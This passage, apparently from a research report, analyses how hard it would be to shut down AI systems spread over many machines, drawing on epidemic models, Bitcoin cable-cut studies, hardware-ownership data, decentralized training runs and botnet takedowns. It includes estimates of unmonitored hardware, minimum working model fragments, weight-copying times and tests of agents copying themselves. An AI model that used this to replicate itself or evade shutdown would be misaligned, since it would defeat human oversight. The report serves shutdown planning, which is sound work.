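Hoffmann and Caramanis compare this to a very long game of whack-a-mole. The controller succeeds only if no such outbreak happens during the last stage. This is so unlikely that the average number of attempts needed grows faster than any power of *N*.

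The theorem concerns trees that grow without limit, and it may have little bearing on trees of realistic size. The information a detector must provide per unit of time grows like √(log log *N*), which is about 1.6 for a million nodes and 2.3 for 10¹⁰⁰ nodes (using natural logarithms). A good detector might therefore be adequate for any network that could exist, depending on constants that the theorem doesn't specify. However, false alarms can use up a small budget in a network of any size.

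More capacity can make up for poor detection. Hoffmann and Caramanis also show that a controller with no detector can clear the tree in an average time proportional to *N*, with a budget that grows only as fast as √*N*. But their formula multiplies √*N* by about 3,000, so a million machines would require a budget about three times the number of machines. They recommend developing fast and exact tests, even expensive ones. For an AI system, such a test might check whether a machine holds a particular weights file, rather than look for unusual activity.

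### How well these models fit AI systems

The results on cutwidth and detection are theorems about epidemics, not measurements of AI systems. To predict whether they could remove copies faster than a real system makes them, officials would need to know both rates. Some tests examine whether copying happens at all. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes one in which an AI agent has to keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly shrinks the service. The researchers check whether the agent deploys complete copies of itself on other machines. The copying rate in a controlled test could be very different from the rate outside it.

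Some assumptions in the epidemic models make a shutdown look harder than it is. The models allow a copy to return to a machine as soon as someone clears it, which is realistic for malware on a computer that stays online. However, officials can leave a machine switched off or cancel its account. The models also treat every machine as a possible host, but a large AI model needs a group of powerful processors and time to transfer a very large file. Copying slows down as suitable machines run out.

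Other assumptions make shutdown look too easy. The clearing method assumes that officials can clear one machine hundreds of times faster by putting their whole budget on it, but a hundred technicians can't switch off a server a hundred times as fast as one technician. The cutwidth results also assume that copies spread only to neighbours on a fixed map. A system with internet access and valid login details could start a copy in any data centre that accepts them, so clearing machines in a careful order would protect very little.

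The complete graph also describes such a system poorly. In that model, a copy surrounded by 9,999 free machines spreads 9,999 times as fast as a copy with one free machine, but a real copy has limited bandwidth for sending out its weights. The simple race between *b* and *d* is probably a better guide while there are plenty of free machines. It assumes that removals are independent, though, and cancelling one stolen password might remove every copy that depends on it.

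## Measurements: where real networks can be cut

Nobody appears to have published how many cuts would stop a real AI deployment. Outsiders would need a map of its machines and links, and companies don't release one. The closest case researchers have measured is Bitcoin, a digital currency whose software has run since 2009 on thousands of computers with many owners.

### Bitcoin and undersea cables

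Wu and Neumueller (2026), in *Bitcoin Under Stress*, estimated how many undersea cables would have to fail before a significant share of Bitcoin's nodes lost contact with the rest. They combined more than eight million observations of nodes from 2014 to 2025 with a map of 658 cables. They also collected 385 reports of cable faults and kept the 68 that matched independent signs of an internet outage.

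Their model contains 225 countries, joined by 354 cable links and 325 links across land borders. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Remove some share of the cable links. The land links always stay.
2. Find the largest group of countries that can still reach one another.
3. Count every Bitcoin node outside that group as disconnected.
4. Check whether the internet providers of the remaining nodes can still exchange traffic.

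Wu and Neumueller ran 1,000 simulations for each share of cables removed. Their threshold is the smallest share whose removal disconnects more than 10% of the nodes, which is much less damage than the percolation threshold requires.

| What someone removes | Share removed at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Cables at random | 72% to 92%, depending on the year |
| Cables with the most connections first | 45% |
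| Most central cables first | 20% |
| Largest hosting networks first | 5% of routing capacity |

The random threshold fell from 92% in 2014 to 72% in 2021, partly because new nodes clustered in a few countries. By 2025 it had risen to 78%.

A cable is central if many of the shortest routes between countries run through it, and the most central ones join Europe to North America. Cutting 20 per cent of the model's cable links at once would be a huge operation, because that is about 71 links, some of which may represent several parallel cables.

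The last row of the table measures routing capacity, so its 5% can't be compared directly with the 20% above it. But that cut would probably be much easier to make. The five networks with the most nodes belonged to the hosting companies Hetzner and OVH, the internet provider Comcast, Amazon and Google. Stopping them would take orders to five companies, and Wu and Neumueller compare this to coordinated action by regulators in several countries.

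Real cable faults have so far been consistent with the model. In 87% of the verified cases, the number of Bitcoin nodes changed by less than 5%. The largest fault came in March 2024, when seabed movements off Côte d'Ivoire damaged seven or eight cables and disrupted 13 African countries. The region had only five to seven Bitcoin nodes, and the worldwide count fell by 2.5%, which is within its normal variation. This fault removed only 1% to 2% of the world's cables, so the record confirms that small failures do little harm but can't be used to test a threshold of 72% or more.

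### Nodes in unknown places

Of the nodes that Wu and Neumueller counted, the share using Tor, a network of relay servers that hides the location of the machines that use it, rose from 2% in 2019 to 64% by 2025. Much of the growth followed China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining.

Since nobody can put these nodes on a map, Wu and Neumueller calculated the random threshold for 2025 under several assumptions about them.

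| Assumption about the Tor nodes | Cables lost at random at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 78% |
| Same countries as the visible nodes | 70% |
| Spread evenly over all countries with nodes | 68% |
| Same countries as the Tor relays | 70% |
| All in Tonga, which has one cable | 12% |
| Lost only if the Tor relays fail | 86% |

Wu and Neumueller consider the last row the most realistic. Germany, France and the Netherlands host most of Tor's relay capacity and have many cables and land links, so random cable failures rarely cut off the relays. They conclude that Tor makes Bitcoin harder to disrupt. The 86% may be too high, though, because this version of the model appears to ignore whether the hidden nodes' own countries are still connected.

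The same model assumes that Tor stops working once less than half of its relay capacity survives. Under that assumption, the three governments could disconnect every hidden node by shutting down the relays on their territory, without cutting any cables, at least until new relays replaced the old ones. Hiding a machine protects it from direct removal, but the machine may then depend on visible servers. A hidden copy of an AI agent could similarly depend on a cloud account or a model provider that officials can find.

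### Why losing 10% of nodes doesn't halt Bitcoin

Losing 10% of its nodes would hardly affect Bitcoin's ability to run. Wu and Neumueller chose that figure because a loss that size measurably slows the spread of messages and may cause some miners to waste their work. They counted 20,766 nodes in 2025, so a 10% loss would leave about 18,700. Removing every node with a visible location would still leave 13,254. These counts include only nodes that accept incoming connections, roughly 40% of the estimated total, which suggests that Bitcoin had around 52,000 nodes.

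In the model, removing 98% of the cable links disconnects only about 46% of the visible nodes. Most of these would probably still be running in working groups, because the land links never fail and each continent therefore stays connected. If the Americas lost all their cables, the model would count either their nodes or those of Europe and Asia as disconnected, although nodes on the same side could still reach one another. The study therefore measures what was earlier called splitting, rather than halting, for AI systems.

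Wu and Neumueller say that their method would work for any network that relies on shared physical infrastructure, but they don't apply it to AI, and Bitcoin is an imperfect comparison. A replica of a large AI model needs a group of expensive chips, which limits where it can run, whereas a Bitcoin node can run on an ordinary computer. Bitcoin's nodes also have thousands of owners, while one company's control plane may direct every official replica of an AI model.

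### Networks at national borders

A government that wants to isolate an AI system inside its territory could act on the networks that carry traffic across the border. In *Borders and Gateways* (2019), Leyba, Edwards and colleagues simulated the routes that traffic takes into and out of a country, and calculated the share of routes that each border network could intercept. A network that could intercept a large share is a *chokepoint*.

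*Quantifying Nations Exposure to Traffic Observation and Selective Tampering* (2021) uses observed routes instead of simulated ones, and gives more weight to networks that serve more of the country's internet addresses. The two methods can give different results. Suppose nine small providers each have 1% of a country's addresses and connect through border network X, while one large provider has the other 91% and connects through Y. If each provider counts as one route, X carries 90% of the routes but serves only 9% of the addresses.

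Both methods measure how much traffic a network's operator could watch or tamper with, not how many cuts would isolate a country. Suppose three border networks carry 60%, 30% and 10% of a country's routes. Blocking the first two may stop less than 90% of the traffic, because if routes can change, all of it may be rerouted to the third. Isolating the country completely requires blocking all three, plus any satellite links.

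The national figures may be a poor guide to how easily an AI system can be cut off. A data centre may use only a few addresses and have its own private cables, so the relevant measure is the number of routes leaving that building.

### Where AI hardware is and who owns it

Maps show that AI hardware is much more concentrated than cables. Most of the hardware figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips. It measures computing power in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of calculations per second.

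| Way of dividing the world's AI computing power | Largest holders | Their estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| By country | United States | 72% of the power added since 2022 |
| By owner | Five American companies | 71% at the end of 2025 |
| By developer using it | Five AI developers | Probably under half at the end of 2025 |
| By site | 99 data centres | 46% in December 2026 |

The country figure comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and puts China's share at about 10%. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, reached a similar result from different evidence. They listed 9,946 data centres of all kinds, identified those probably used for AI, and found that the United States had 67% of the AI sites' power capacity in 2024. If companies carry out their published plans, 391 AI sites will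 have a combined capacity of 48.5 gigawatts in 2030. The United States, China and Britain would host 81% of that capacity, and the four largest campuses would hold about a fifth.

If every undersea cable failed, AI systems in the United States would lose most of their foreign users, but roughly 70% of the world's AI hardware would still be connected within the country.

The five largest owners are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google had about a quarter of the world total, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). American companies also own much of the capacity in other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found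 that American companies operated 18% of them. Weighted by investment, their share was 48%, and for AI projects it was 56%.

The physical links are highly redundant, but a few companies own most of the machines. Someone planning a shutdown would usually need fewer separate actions if they went to those companies instead of cutting cables.

### How many owners stand behind one model

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and the notes to its *AI Chip Owners*, Anthropic had arrangements with at least four suppliers by May 2026: Amazon, Google, the cloud company CoreWeave, and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. OpenAI had at least five: Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google.

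If five suppliers each have an independent 99% chance of stopping their machines, all five succeed 95% of the time, compared with 37% for a hundred independent shutdowns with the same chance of success. This assumes that each supplier can find the right machines and has a reliable way to stop them together.

An order to the developer alone could miss part of the service. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on hardware that OpenAI doesn't control. Epoch AI estimates that counting this hardware would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, and by at most 50%. Its estimate for Anthropic's models on other companies' clouds is also about 25%.

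A large developer can also have thousands of replicas in one place. In late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. If one replica needs the equivalent of 64 H100s, which fits Anthropic's description of its own models, the site has room for about 23,000 replicas, and its owner could stop them all by shutting it down.

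### Hardware outside the large companies

The concentration of ownership is less reassuring if somebody copies the weights and runs the model elsewhere. The world's AI chips totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including some not yet in operation. Owners outside the five largest held 29% of that, or 5.8 million, which would be enough for about 90,000 replicas at 64 per replica.

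This calculation is rough. H100-equivalents measure speed, but whether a model fits on a group of chips depends mostly on their memory and the connections between them. The owners of nearly all this hardware are also using it for something else. Still, the calculation shows that concentrated ownership does little to make shutdown reliable when the smallest working fragment is so small. If the five companies held 99% of the world's AI computing power instead of 71%, the remaining 1% would still have room for about 3,000 replicas.

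Hardware held by other AI developers could matter too. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceX's AI division together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by the middle estimate for each. That was about 38% of the roughly 16 million then in operation. The rest, often the same kinds of chips, run smaller developers' models, recommendation systems and many other programs.

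The developers' share of the world's computing power may grow quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic hold 20% of the total and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years. Others would then hold a smaller share of the world's hardware, though the amount they hold would still rise.

Some hardware doesn't appear in the ownership figures. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total and enough for some 10,000 replicas. One sign of smuggling is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Trade records can show that such chips exist, but not which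 buildings they are in, which a shutdown team would need to know.

### Power supplies that don't depend on the grid

Cutting the grid supply to an AI data centre may not stop the machines in it, because these sites increasingly have more than one source of electricity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that they normally have backup generators, usually diesel, which analysts can spot in satellite images. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site at its peak. At the largest AI sites, companies are increasingly installing much less backup power, so a grid cut there might slow the system or stop part of it.

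Some sites also have their own power plants for everyday use, because a connection to the grid can take years. Xie and colleagues project that such plants, mostly gas turbines, will supply 20% of the electricity for American AI data centres by 2030. In Texas they would account for about half of the new capacity. Disconnecting one of these sites from the grid might have no effect, and a site with both a power plant and a grid connection needs at least two cuts. However, the cuts are on or near the site, and permits often state how many generators and turbines it has.

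### What the maps leave out

The 99 data centres that Epoch AI has mapped hold an estimated 46% of the world's deployed AI computing power, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Many of the unmapped sites are smaller than 100 megawatts. Even a 50-megawatt site, small compared with Colossus 2, which draws over 1,200 megawatts, could hold hundreds of replicas.

Knowing where a data centre is doesn't reveal what runs there. Developers often keep their rental agreements secret, so Epoch AI sometimes can't tell who uses a site or how much of it they use. The ownership figures show which companies have the chips but not where those chips are. To stop one model, officials would have to link the location and ownership data using information that only the companies have.

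Evidence is thinnest outside the United States. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI computing clusters as lower bounds, because the data cover only verified systems and China publishes little about the rest. Xie and colleagues found direct public evidence of AI use at only 181 of the sites they examined, and identified others from features such as power capacity and liquid cooling. They don't assume the remaining data centres on their list lack AI hardware.

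The maps also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the AI computing power sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. Epoch AI's map grew from 86 sites in September 2026 to 99 by late November, but its estimated coverage rose only from 44% in September to 46% in December.

These maps show sites but not the links between them, so nobody outside the companies can calculate a minimum cut. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings with the same owner or operator as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them. The maps also don't show how many control planes each company uses, so the five largest owners could have five off switches between them or several hundred.

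## Experiments: AI models spread over many machines

Companies don't publish maps of their AI systems, but groups that train models on machines scattered across the internet report the number of machines, the speed of the connections, and what happened when machines dropped out.

### Spreading a model over slow connections

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, also called *parameters*, to reduce its errors on example text. Machines that train a model together have to keep combining their adjustments, which requires sending a lot of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model like DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years with the simplest method and home connections of 60 megabits per second (Mb/s).

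In 2022 and 2023, researchers developed two ways around this. One, DiLoCo, puts a complete copy of the model at each site. The sites train separately for up to 500 steps before combining their results, which cuts the traffic between them by a factor of up to 500. This makes the model somewhat worse. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the computing power.

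SWARM instead gives each machine a few consecutive layers of the model, as in the fourteen-machine example. Petals, the volunteer network, splits models in a similar way to run them. This method suits large models better than small ones, because doubling a model's width doubles the data that passes between stages but quadruples the calculation within each stage.

For a shutdown, the important difference is that every DiLoCo site has a replica, while a SWARM machine holds only a shard.

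*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an early volunteer project that finished a training run in 22 days, when a server with eight GPUs would have taken more than three months. By 2025, a public run had reached 7.5 billion parameters.

More recent training runs are better documented. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the company Prime Intellect organised on three continents. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues trained a model seven times as large (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B partly on volunteers' machines, over half of which had gaming graphics cards (*Agora*, 2026).

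| Run | Parameters | Machines at once | Connections | Speed compared with one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 servers with 8 H100 GPUs each | 500 to 4,000 Mb/s | 83% worldwide, 96% within the United States |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | About 24 sites on average, with at least 8 B200 GPUs each | 500 Mb/s down, 110 Mb/s up | 94.5% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | About 60 volunteers' machines and 44 of the operator's | At least 200 Mb/s | 63% |

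The last column isn't fully comparable between runs. For INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, it is the share of time the machines spent computing instead of communicating. For Pluralis-8B, it is the text processed per unit of computing power relative to an H100 cluster, so it also includes losses besides communication.

### Whole copies at every site

In the INTELLECT-1 run, each server trained alone for about 38 minutes. The servers then combined their results, which typically took two minutes within the United States and eight minutes worldwide. Every server sent a signal every two seconds, and the software dropped any server that had sent none for six seconds. When a server dropped out, the run therefore lost at most the work that server had done since the servers last combined their results. A new server needed 30 to 60 minutes to copy the model from a running one, and the others paused while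 it did so.

In the worst failure, four of the twelve servers disappeared at once. This threatened the stability of the training, so Jaghouar and colleagues went back to a *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model. The eight remaining servers still had complete copies of the model, so the loss interrupted the training but did not come close to halting the model.

The Covenant-72B training run had spare sites ready to fill gaps. On average, 24.4 sites submitted work in each round, and the system used the work of 16.9 of them. The resulting model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, an older model that Meta trained in data centres on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%.

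The sites exchanged their results through storage accounts at one company, Cloudflare. If Cloudflare had closed those accounts, the joint training would have stopped, at least until the participants found other storage, but every site would still have had the whole model.

Whole copies also help inside large data centres. Conventional training links all the processors so tightly that one failure stops them all. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, which was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Each time, software restarted the run from a checkpoint, so a single cut can interrupt such a run but won't keep it stopped.

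*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind, simulates much larger clusters. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. In the simulation, conventional training did useful work only 27% of the time. Software that can continue training on fewer machines after a failure raised this to 58%, and dividing the cluster into eight groups, each with a complete copy of the model, raised it to 88%. At least one of the eight groups was practically always training.

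This works because no group waits for the others. A central synchroniser combines results from whichever groups respond, as long as there are enough of them. A group that returns after a failure receives the updates it missed. Without the synchroniser, the groups could presumably keep training separately, but their copies would drift apart.

### One piece per machine

The company Pluralis Research divided the 32 layers of Pluralis-8B into seven stages. It ran the first stage on eight of its own machines and the last on sixteen. Each of the five middle stages had four company machines and about twelve volunteer machines. Over 40 days, 330 volunteer machines joined a total of 669 times and left 607 times.

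The system handled a lost machine as follows:

1. Programs called trainers send each batch of text through one machine per stage. They update their lists of available machines about every 30 seconds.
2. If a machine doesn't respond, the trainers skip it and use another machine that holds the same stage.
3. The machines in a stage regularly average part of their weights, so each has nearly the same version. A lost machine takes with it only its results from the current step, which lasts about 50 seconds, and small changes it hasn't yet shared.
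4. A volunteer's replacement machine downloads a checkpoint of the stage and follows the training for 500 steps before its work counts. At 50 seconds per step, this takes about seven hours.

Around step 40,000, many volunteers' machines left at once. The model's error rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps, or roughly two days, without anyone intervening. At about the same time, one stage lost many machines, which slowed the whole run because text can move through the stages only as fast as the slowest one allows.

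The run never stopped. By the rule from the fourteen-machine example, stopping it would have taken as many cuts as there were machines in the smallest stage. That was the first stage, with eight machines, all controlled by Pluralis Research, so an order to one company could have stopped a run with about a hundred machines. The volunteers' machines couldn't have continued alone because they held only the 20 middle layers.

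Removing volunteers would have been much less effective, because others were waiting to take their places. The run had room for only about 60 volunteer machines at a time, and 404 of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join never got in.

In *Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025), the machines find good routes themselves using a version of the flow methods described earlier, so the network has no central route planner to remove. In tests where machines in ten locations often joined and left, this reduced training time by up to 45%.

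### Machines that fail without leaving

A machine that stays in the network but works badly can do more harm than one that leaves. Avraham and colleagues tested this with a smaller model of about a billion parameters. When they cut each middle stage from 16 machines to 8, the model still learned about as much per step as in an undisturbed run.

In another test, the researchers kept faulty machines in the network and made them fail repeatedly during weight averaging. Learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed the averaging, and recovered once the faulty machines were gone. In the Pluralis-8B run, a machine therefore shut itself down if it failed in two out of three rounds.

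This fits Doyle and colleagues' view that the Internet's real weakness is parts that keep running but malfunction. Disrupting the connections of a fifth of the machines might slow training more than unplugging half of them, but only until the software removed the disrupted machines.

### Running a finished model

Running a model is easier to spread over many machines than training it, because separate copies can run independently. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used both to improve a model with 32 billion parameters. Contributors' machines ran complete copies of the model to produce solutions to maths and coding problems, and a central cluster used the solutions to adjust the weights. More than 800 machines contributed, according to Epoch AI, and together they did about 4.5 times as much computing as the central cluster.

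Machines could leave at any time without interrupting the run. Each new version of the weights took an average of 14 minutes to reach all the machines. Jaghouar and colleagues warn that the central program assigning tasks was a possible single point of failure. Stopping that program or the training cluster would have stopped the model from improving, but contributors would still have had working copies of the last version they received.

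Other systems split one running model across consumer devices. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) explains that the user's device typically holds the first few layers and other machines hold the rest. The user's device therefore can't run the model on its own.

In data centres, the time needed to replace a failed replica limits the time officials have to stop the others. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) reports that starting a large model can take several minutes even if the weights are already on a local disk, so operators keep spare GPUs ready. Newer software shortens the interruption. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* describes a system that confines each failure to one worker and cuts the resulting stalls by a factor of up to 213. Xu and colleagues made recovery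 about a hundred times faster, partly by keeping a backup of the model's working memory.

The Dynamo paper also found that most failures over 18 weeks stopped the program but left the GPU healthy and other data in its memory intact. A shutdown command that only stops the program could do the same. If the weights are still in memory, restarting the replica may take much less time.

### How small a working fragment can be

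The smallest working fragment of a model depends mainly on memory:

memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

At the common precision of 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 32 billion parameters takes 64 GB. This is close to the 62 GB that INTELLECT-2 sent to its contributors. Working memory mostly holds intermediate results for the text the model has already processed. The published design of Covenant-72B, whose weights are public, implies that these results take about 2.7 GB for a conversation of 8,192 tokens.

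Compression lowers the requirement. One method, *quantisation*, stores each parameter with fewer bits, which usually reduces quality somewhat. Using 8 bits instead of 16 halves the size of the weights, and using 4 bits halves it again.

The table allows 4 GB of working memory, enough for about one user. The figures are calculated minimums, and real software needs some extra memory on every device.

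| Model | Bits per parameter | Memory needed | H100 GPUs (80 GB each) | Gaming cards (24 GB each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 16 | 21 GB | 1 | 1 |
| Covenant-72B | 16 | 148 GB | 2 | 7 |
| Covenant-72B | 4 | 40 GB | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 16 | 1,346 GB | 17 | 57 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 8 | 675 GB | 9 | 29 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 4 | 340 GB | 5 | 15 |

A standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory. It can easily hold Covenant-72B, but DeepSeek v3 fits only when compressed to 4 bits. This compression reduces the smallest working fragment of DeepSeek v3 from three servers to one. The compressed model would need 15 machines with one gaming card each, close to the 16 assumed in the percolation example.

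The number of machines used to train a model is a poor guide to how many it needs to run. Pluralis-8B was trained on about a hundred machines, but the finished model fits on one gaming graphics card.

These minimums are much smaller than the replicas that companies use to serve many customers quickly. With the 64 H100-equivalents per replica assumed in the previous section, the hardware not owned by the five largest owners could run about 90,000 replicas. If a replica needs only five, the same hardware could run about 1.2 million, though each would be slower and serve few users.

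A model spread over home connections would be slower still, because every token has to pass through all the machines in turn. The volunteers' machines in the Pluralis-8B run had a median network delay of 28 milliseconds. At that delay, 15 machines would add 0.4 seconds per token, or seven minutes for a 1,000-token answer. With 57 machines, the same answer would take 27 minutes. That might be fast enough for an agent working on a long task.

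Compression also makes a model faster to copy. At INTELLECT-2's average speed of about 590 Mb/s, DeepSeek v3 would take five hours to transfer at 16 bits and 76 minutes at 4 bits. Transfer time limits how fast new copies can be made while others are being removed, although finding suitable machines might take much longer. Some safety tests examine whether AI agents can copy models to other machines by themselves, but in the experiments described here people chose to contribute the machines.

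### How far such training could scale

In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest runs in data centres. The computing used by internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the largest models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

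Epoch AI doubts that this will happen by 2030. It thinks the bandwidth problem is solvable and that finding enough hardware will be harder. It estimates that the networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, based on the size of Bitcoin and of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ calculations, by the usual rule of six calculations per parameter for each token. That is within the range Epoch AI gave for earlier runs, so Covenant-72B doesn't show a jump in scale.

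A single company could spread training much further, because it can connect its own data centres with fast private links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible training run that would use 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts each before they try this.

These limits apply to training new models outside large data centres. They do little to stop people from running copies of a model that a company has already trained, since running a model takes far less hardware than training one.

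### Nobody tried to cut these systems off

The contributors and operators in these experiments wanted the runs to succeed. Machines left because contributors withdrew them, because of accidents, or because the researchers were testing a failure. Someone trying to stop a run would choose targets more carefully, and these runs had several obvious ones. INTELLECT-1 connected all its servers through one private network service, and Covenant-72B used a validator program to select which results to include. Pluralis-8B had an admission service that gave each machine a short-lived credential, so the operator could exclude a machine by refusing to renew its credential.

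Losing a central service doesn't always stop training. The program that monitored the Pluralis-8B network was offline for about two days in May 2026 while the training continued. Without deliberate tests, it is hard to know which other services the runs could have continued without, or for how long.

Operators who expected an attack could also have prepared, for example by storing copies of every stage with several companies. Some are already removing central parts for other reasons. Jaghouar and colleagues plan to replace INTELLECT-2's central task assignment with a peer-to-peer system, so that the network can grow and has no single point of failure.

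## Records of earlier attempts to stop distributed systems

Police, governments and security companies have tried for many years to stop distributed systems whose owners wanted them to keep running. None of these systems was an AI model, but the records show how many separate actions a shutdown took, what survived it and how long the effect lasted. Large cloud outages provide different evidence, because in them a single fault stopped machines that were meant to back each other up.

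### Botnets with and without a centre

In the older type of botnet, every infected computer, or *bot*, receives instructions from central servers. Seizing the servers leaves the bots running but without instructions, so the number of seizures needed depends on the number of servers, not the number of bots. In March 2026, American authorities seized internet domains and virtual servers behind four botnets, while police in Canada and Germany took action against the people running them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the four had infected more than three million devices, mostly ones such as web cameras and home routers.

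In a *peer-to-peer* botnet, the bots pass orders to one another, so the botnet does not depend on a central server that could be seized. *SoK*, a 2013 paper by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, assessed all eleven peer-to-peer botnets then active. Some also used a few central servers, but shutting those down usually achieved little, because the bots could direct one another to new ones.

Peer-to-peer botnets have a different weakness. Each bot keeps a list of other bots, but no central authority confirms that the machines on the list are genuine, so defenders can join the network and change the lists. In *sinkholing*, they replace the entries with their own servers, so that the bots report to them. In *partitioning*, they destroy entries until the network breaks into unusable pieces.

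Rossow and colleagues think defenders should usually choose sinkholing over partitioning. A partition is almost impossible to reverse and cuts defenders off from the infected machines, whereas a sinkhole records which machines are still active. Officials who split an AI system into isolated pieces might likewise lose their only way of finding the pieces that still run.

The researchers also isolated single bots in live networks. This worked every time, but bots that others could contact directly soon recovered because other bots still had their addresses. The researchers concluded that a partition might fail unless it covered the whole network. According to the theory of self-repairing networks, removing machines one at a time might fail too.

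A study of four botnet families found that Kelihos and ZeroAccess were open to disruption, while Zeus and Sality were "highly resilient" to sinkholing. But the botnets that were easy to disrupt didn't necessarily disappear sooner. ZeroAccess was one of the longest-lived, although it was fairly simple to sinkhole. Defenders sinkholed one version of Kelihos in September 2011 and the next in March 2012, and a third was soon running. *Peer Pressure* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike's account of the Sality takedown, mentions another operation against Kelihos in 2017.

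### How many machines the defenders missed

Rossow and colleagues counted bots in two ways. A *crawler* contacts a bot, requests its list of other machines, contacts those machines, and so on. A *sensor* is a machine that joins the network and waits for bots to contact it. On one day in November 2012, 8,244 addresses in the larger of two Sality networks answered the crawler, while 912,090 contacted the sensor, about 110 times as many. Most bots were behind firewalls or similar equipment that blocks incoming connections, so the crawler couldn't reach them.

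The sensor also missed some machines, recording only 91% of the addresses that had answered the crawler. If it had an independent 91% chance of recording each bot, it would have about a 0.01% chance of recording every bot in a group of just 100.

Other counts overstated the number of infected machines. In the Zeus network, a sensor recorded about 193,000 addresses in a day but only about 140,000 distinct bots, because many bots changed address. The network also gained up to 25,000 new infections a day, so any list of its bots was out of date before anyone could finish it.

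Defenders can take down a botnet without a complete list of its bots because bots regularly contact other machines. Once the defenders' servers are on enough bots' contact lists, bots that nobody has counted will contact them too. Some hidden copies of an AI system might reveal themselves in the same way, for example by logging in to an account that officials already control, but a copy that needed nothing from outside would not.

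### GameOver Zeus, 2014

Rossow and colleagues judged that a lasting takedown of peer-to-peer Zeus, also called GameOver Zeus, would require an attack on the links between bots and simultaneous help from several organisations that register internet domains. American authorities began a takedown about a year later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* puts the botnet's size at 500,000 to one million computers, about a quarter of them in the United States. Police from eleven other countries and more than a dozen companies and other organisations took part. Court orders allowed the authorities to redirect the bots' requests for instructions to a substitute server.

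Some weeks later, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reported that all or nearly all of the active bots were communicating only with the substitute server, but that the number of infected computers had fallen by 31%. In the terms used for AI systems, the operation had isolated almost the whole botnet but left more than two-thirds of it installed.

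Rossow and colleagues warn that when a network has millions of machines, defenders may have to spend a long time maintaining the servers needed to isolate it. An order to isolate an AI system without halting it would probably need continuing enforcement too.

### Emotet, 2021

Emotet's operators used several hundred control servers around the world, partly so that it could survive takedowns. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of the servers. According to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), they shut the system down from the inside and redirected the infected machines to servers run by the police. In April, the authorities used this control to uninstall Emotet from the infected computers.

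The police operation against Emotet went further than the action against GameOver Zeus, because it removed the bots as well as isolating them, but Emotet came back in November 2021. According to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021), another botnet, TrickBot, installed a new version on computers it had already infected. The police had removed the running copies, but somebody still had the code and could use TrickBot's machines to run it.

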